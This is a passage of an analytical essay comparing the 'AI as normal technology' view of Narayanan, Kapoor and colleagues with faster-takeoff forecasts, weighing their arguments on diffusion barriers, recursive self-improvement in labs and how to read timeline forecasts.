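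The other common starting point is the history of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Although both transformed the world, they call them normal because people adopted them over decades and stayed in charge. Factory owners, for instance, had electric motors by the 1890s but got most of the benefit only around the 1920s, after redesigning their buildings and working methods.

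### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most developed version of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but expect that its effects will be held back until people and organisations change. They criticise AI company leaders for ignoring these obstacles, and some critics of the industry for seeing slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. They also criticise people who treat the obstacles as permanent or want to protect every existing profession from AI.

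In medicine, for example, someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly is forgetting that clinical trials take years. But anyone who stops at that objection misses the more useful question of whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster without making them less safe.

However, slow clinical trials and cautious hospitals are weak evidence that takeoff inside a lab would be slow, because a company can have its agents design the next training run without waiting for either. Someone could accept everything Kapoor and colleagues write about medicine and still expect superintelligence by 2030, with cures arriving long afterward.

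Their doubts about recursive self-improvement therefore need separate support, and they offer some. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when a computer can check the result and what it can do on open-ended work. In their own tests, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. These tests are relevant because they measure something close to the ability that brought the two groups together in METR's pilot. But the results cover only the models they tried, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

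Narayanan's further reason for doubt is that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed down. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models will tend to have the same ideas. However, a frontier lab can find out within months whether its new model is better than the last one, and most sciences don't get feedback that quickly. He would answer that a lab can easily measure output and only later discover that it was optimising the wrong thing.

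This view also affects what counts as evidence. Kapoor and colleagues already expect rapid gains on checkable tasks, so another record score doesn't count against their view. The same score should surprise someone who expected those gains to stall without a conceptual breakthrough.

Williams sympathises with the sceptics and counts Narayanan among the responsible ones, but thinks their arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the effects on society more gradual than believers expect. They don't show that AI development will lead to a different outcome. In Williams's view, none of the arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that the believers may be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously.

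This is persuasive as a point about policy, since a government should prepare for superintelligence whether it is due in 2032 or 2050. It does less to settle the argument about timelines, which is entirely about speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a more hostile reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI will improve.

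In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. The 2023 debate suggests that understanding the other view is easier than finding a middle ground. A median or average forecast can also suggest a middle ground that doesn't exist. If half of a panel expected AGI in 2032 and the other half in 2068, the average would be 2050, a date nobody on the panel expected.
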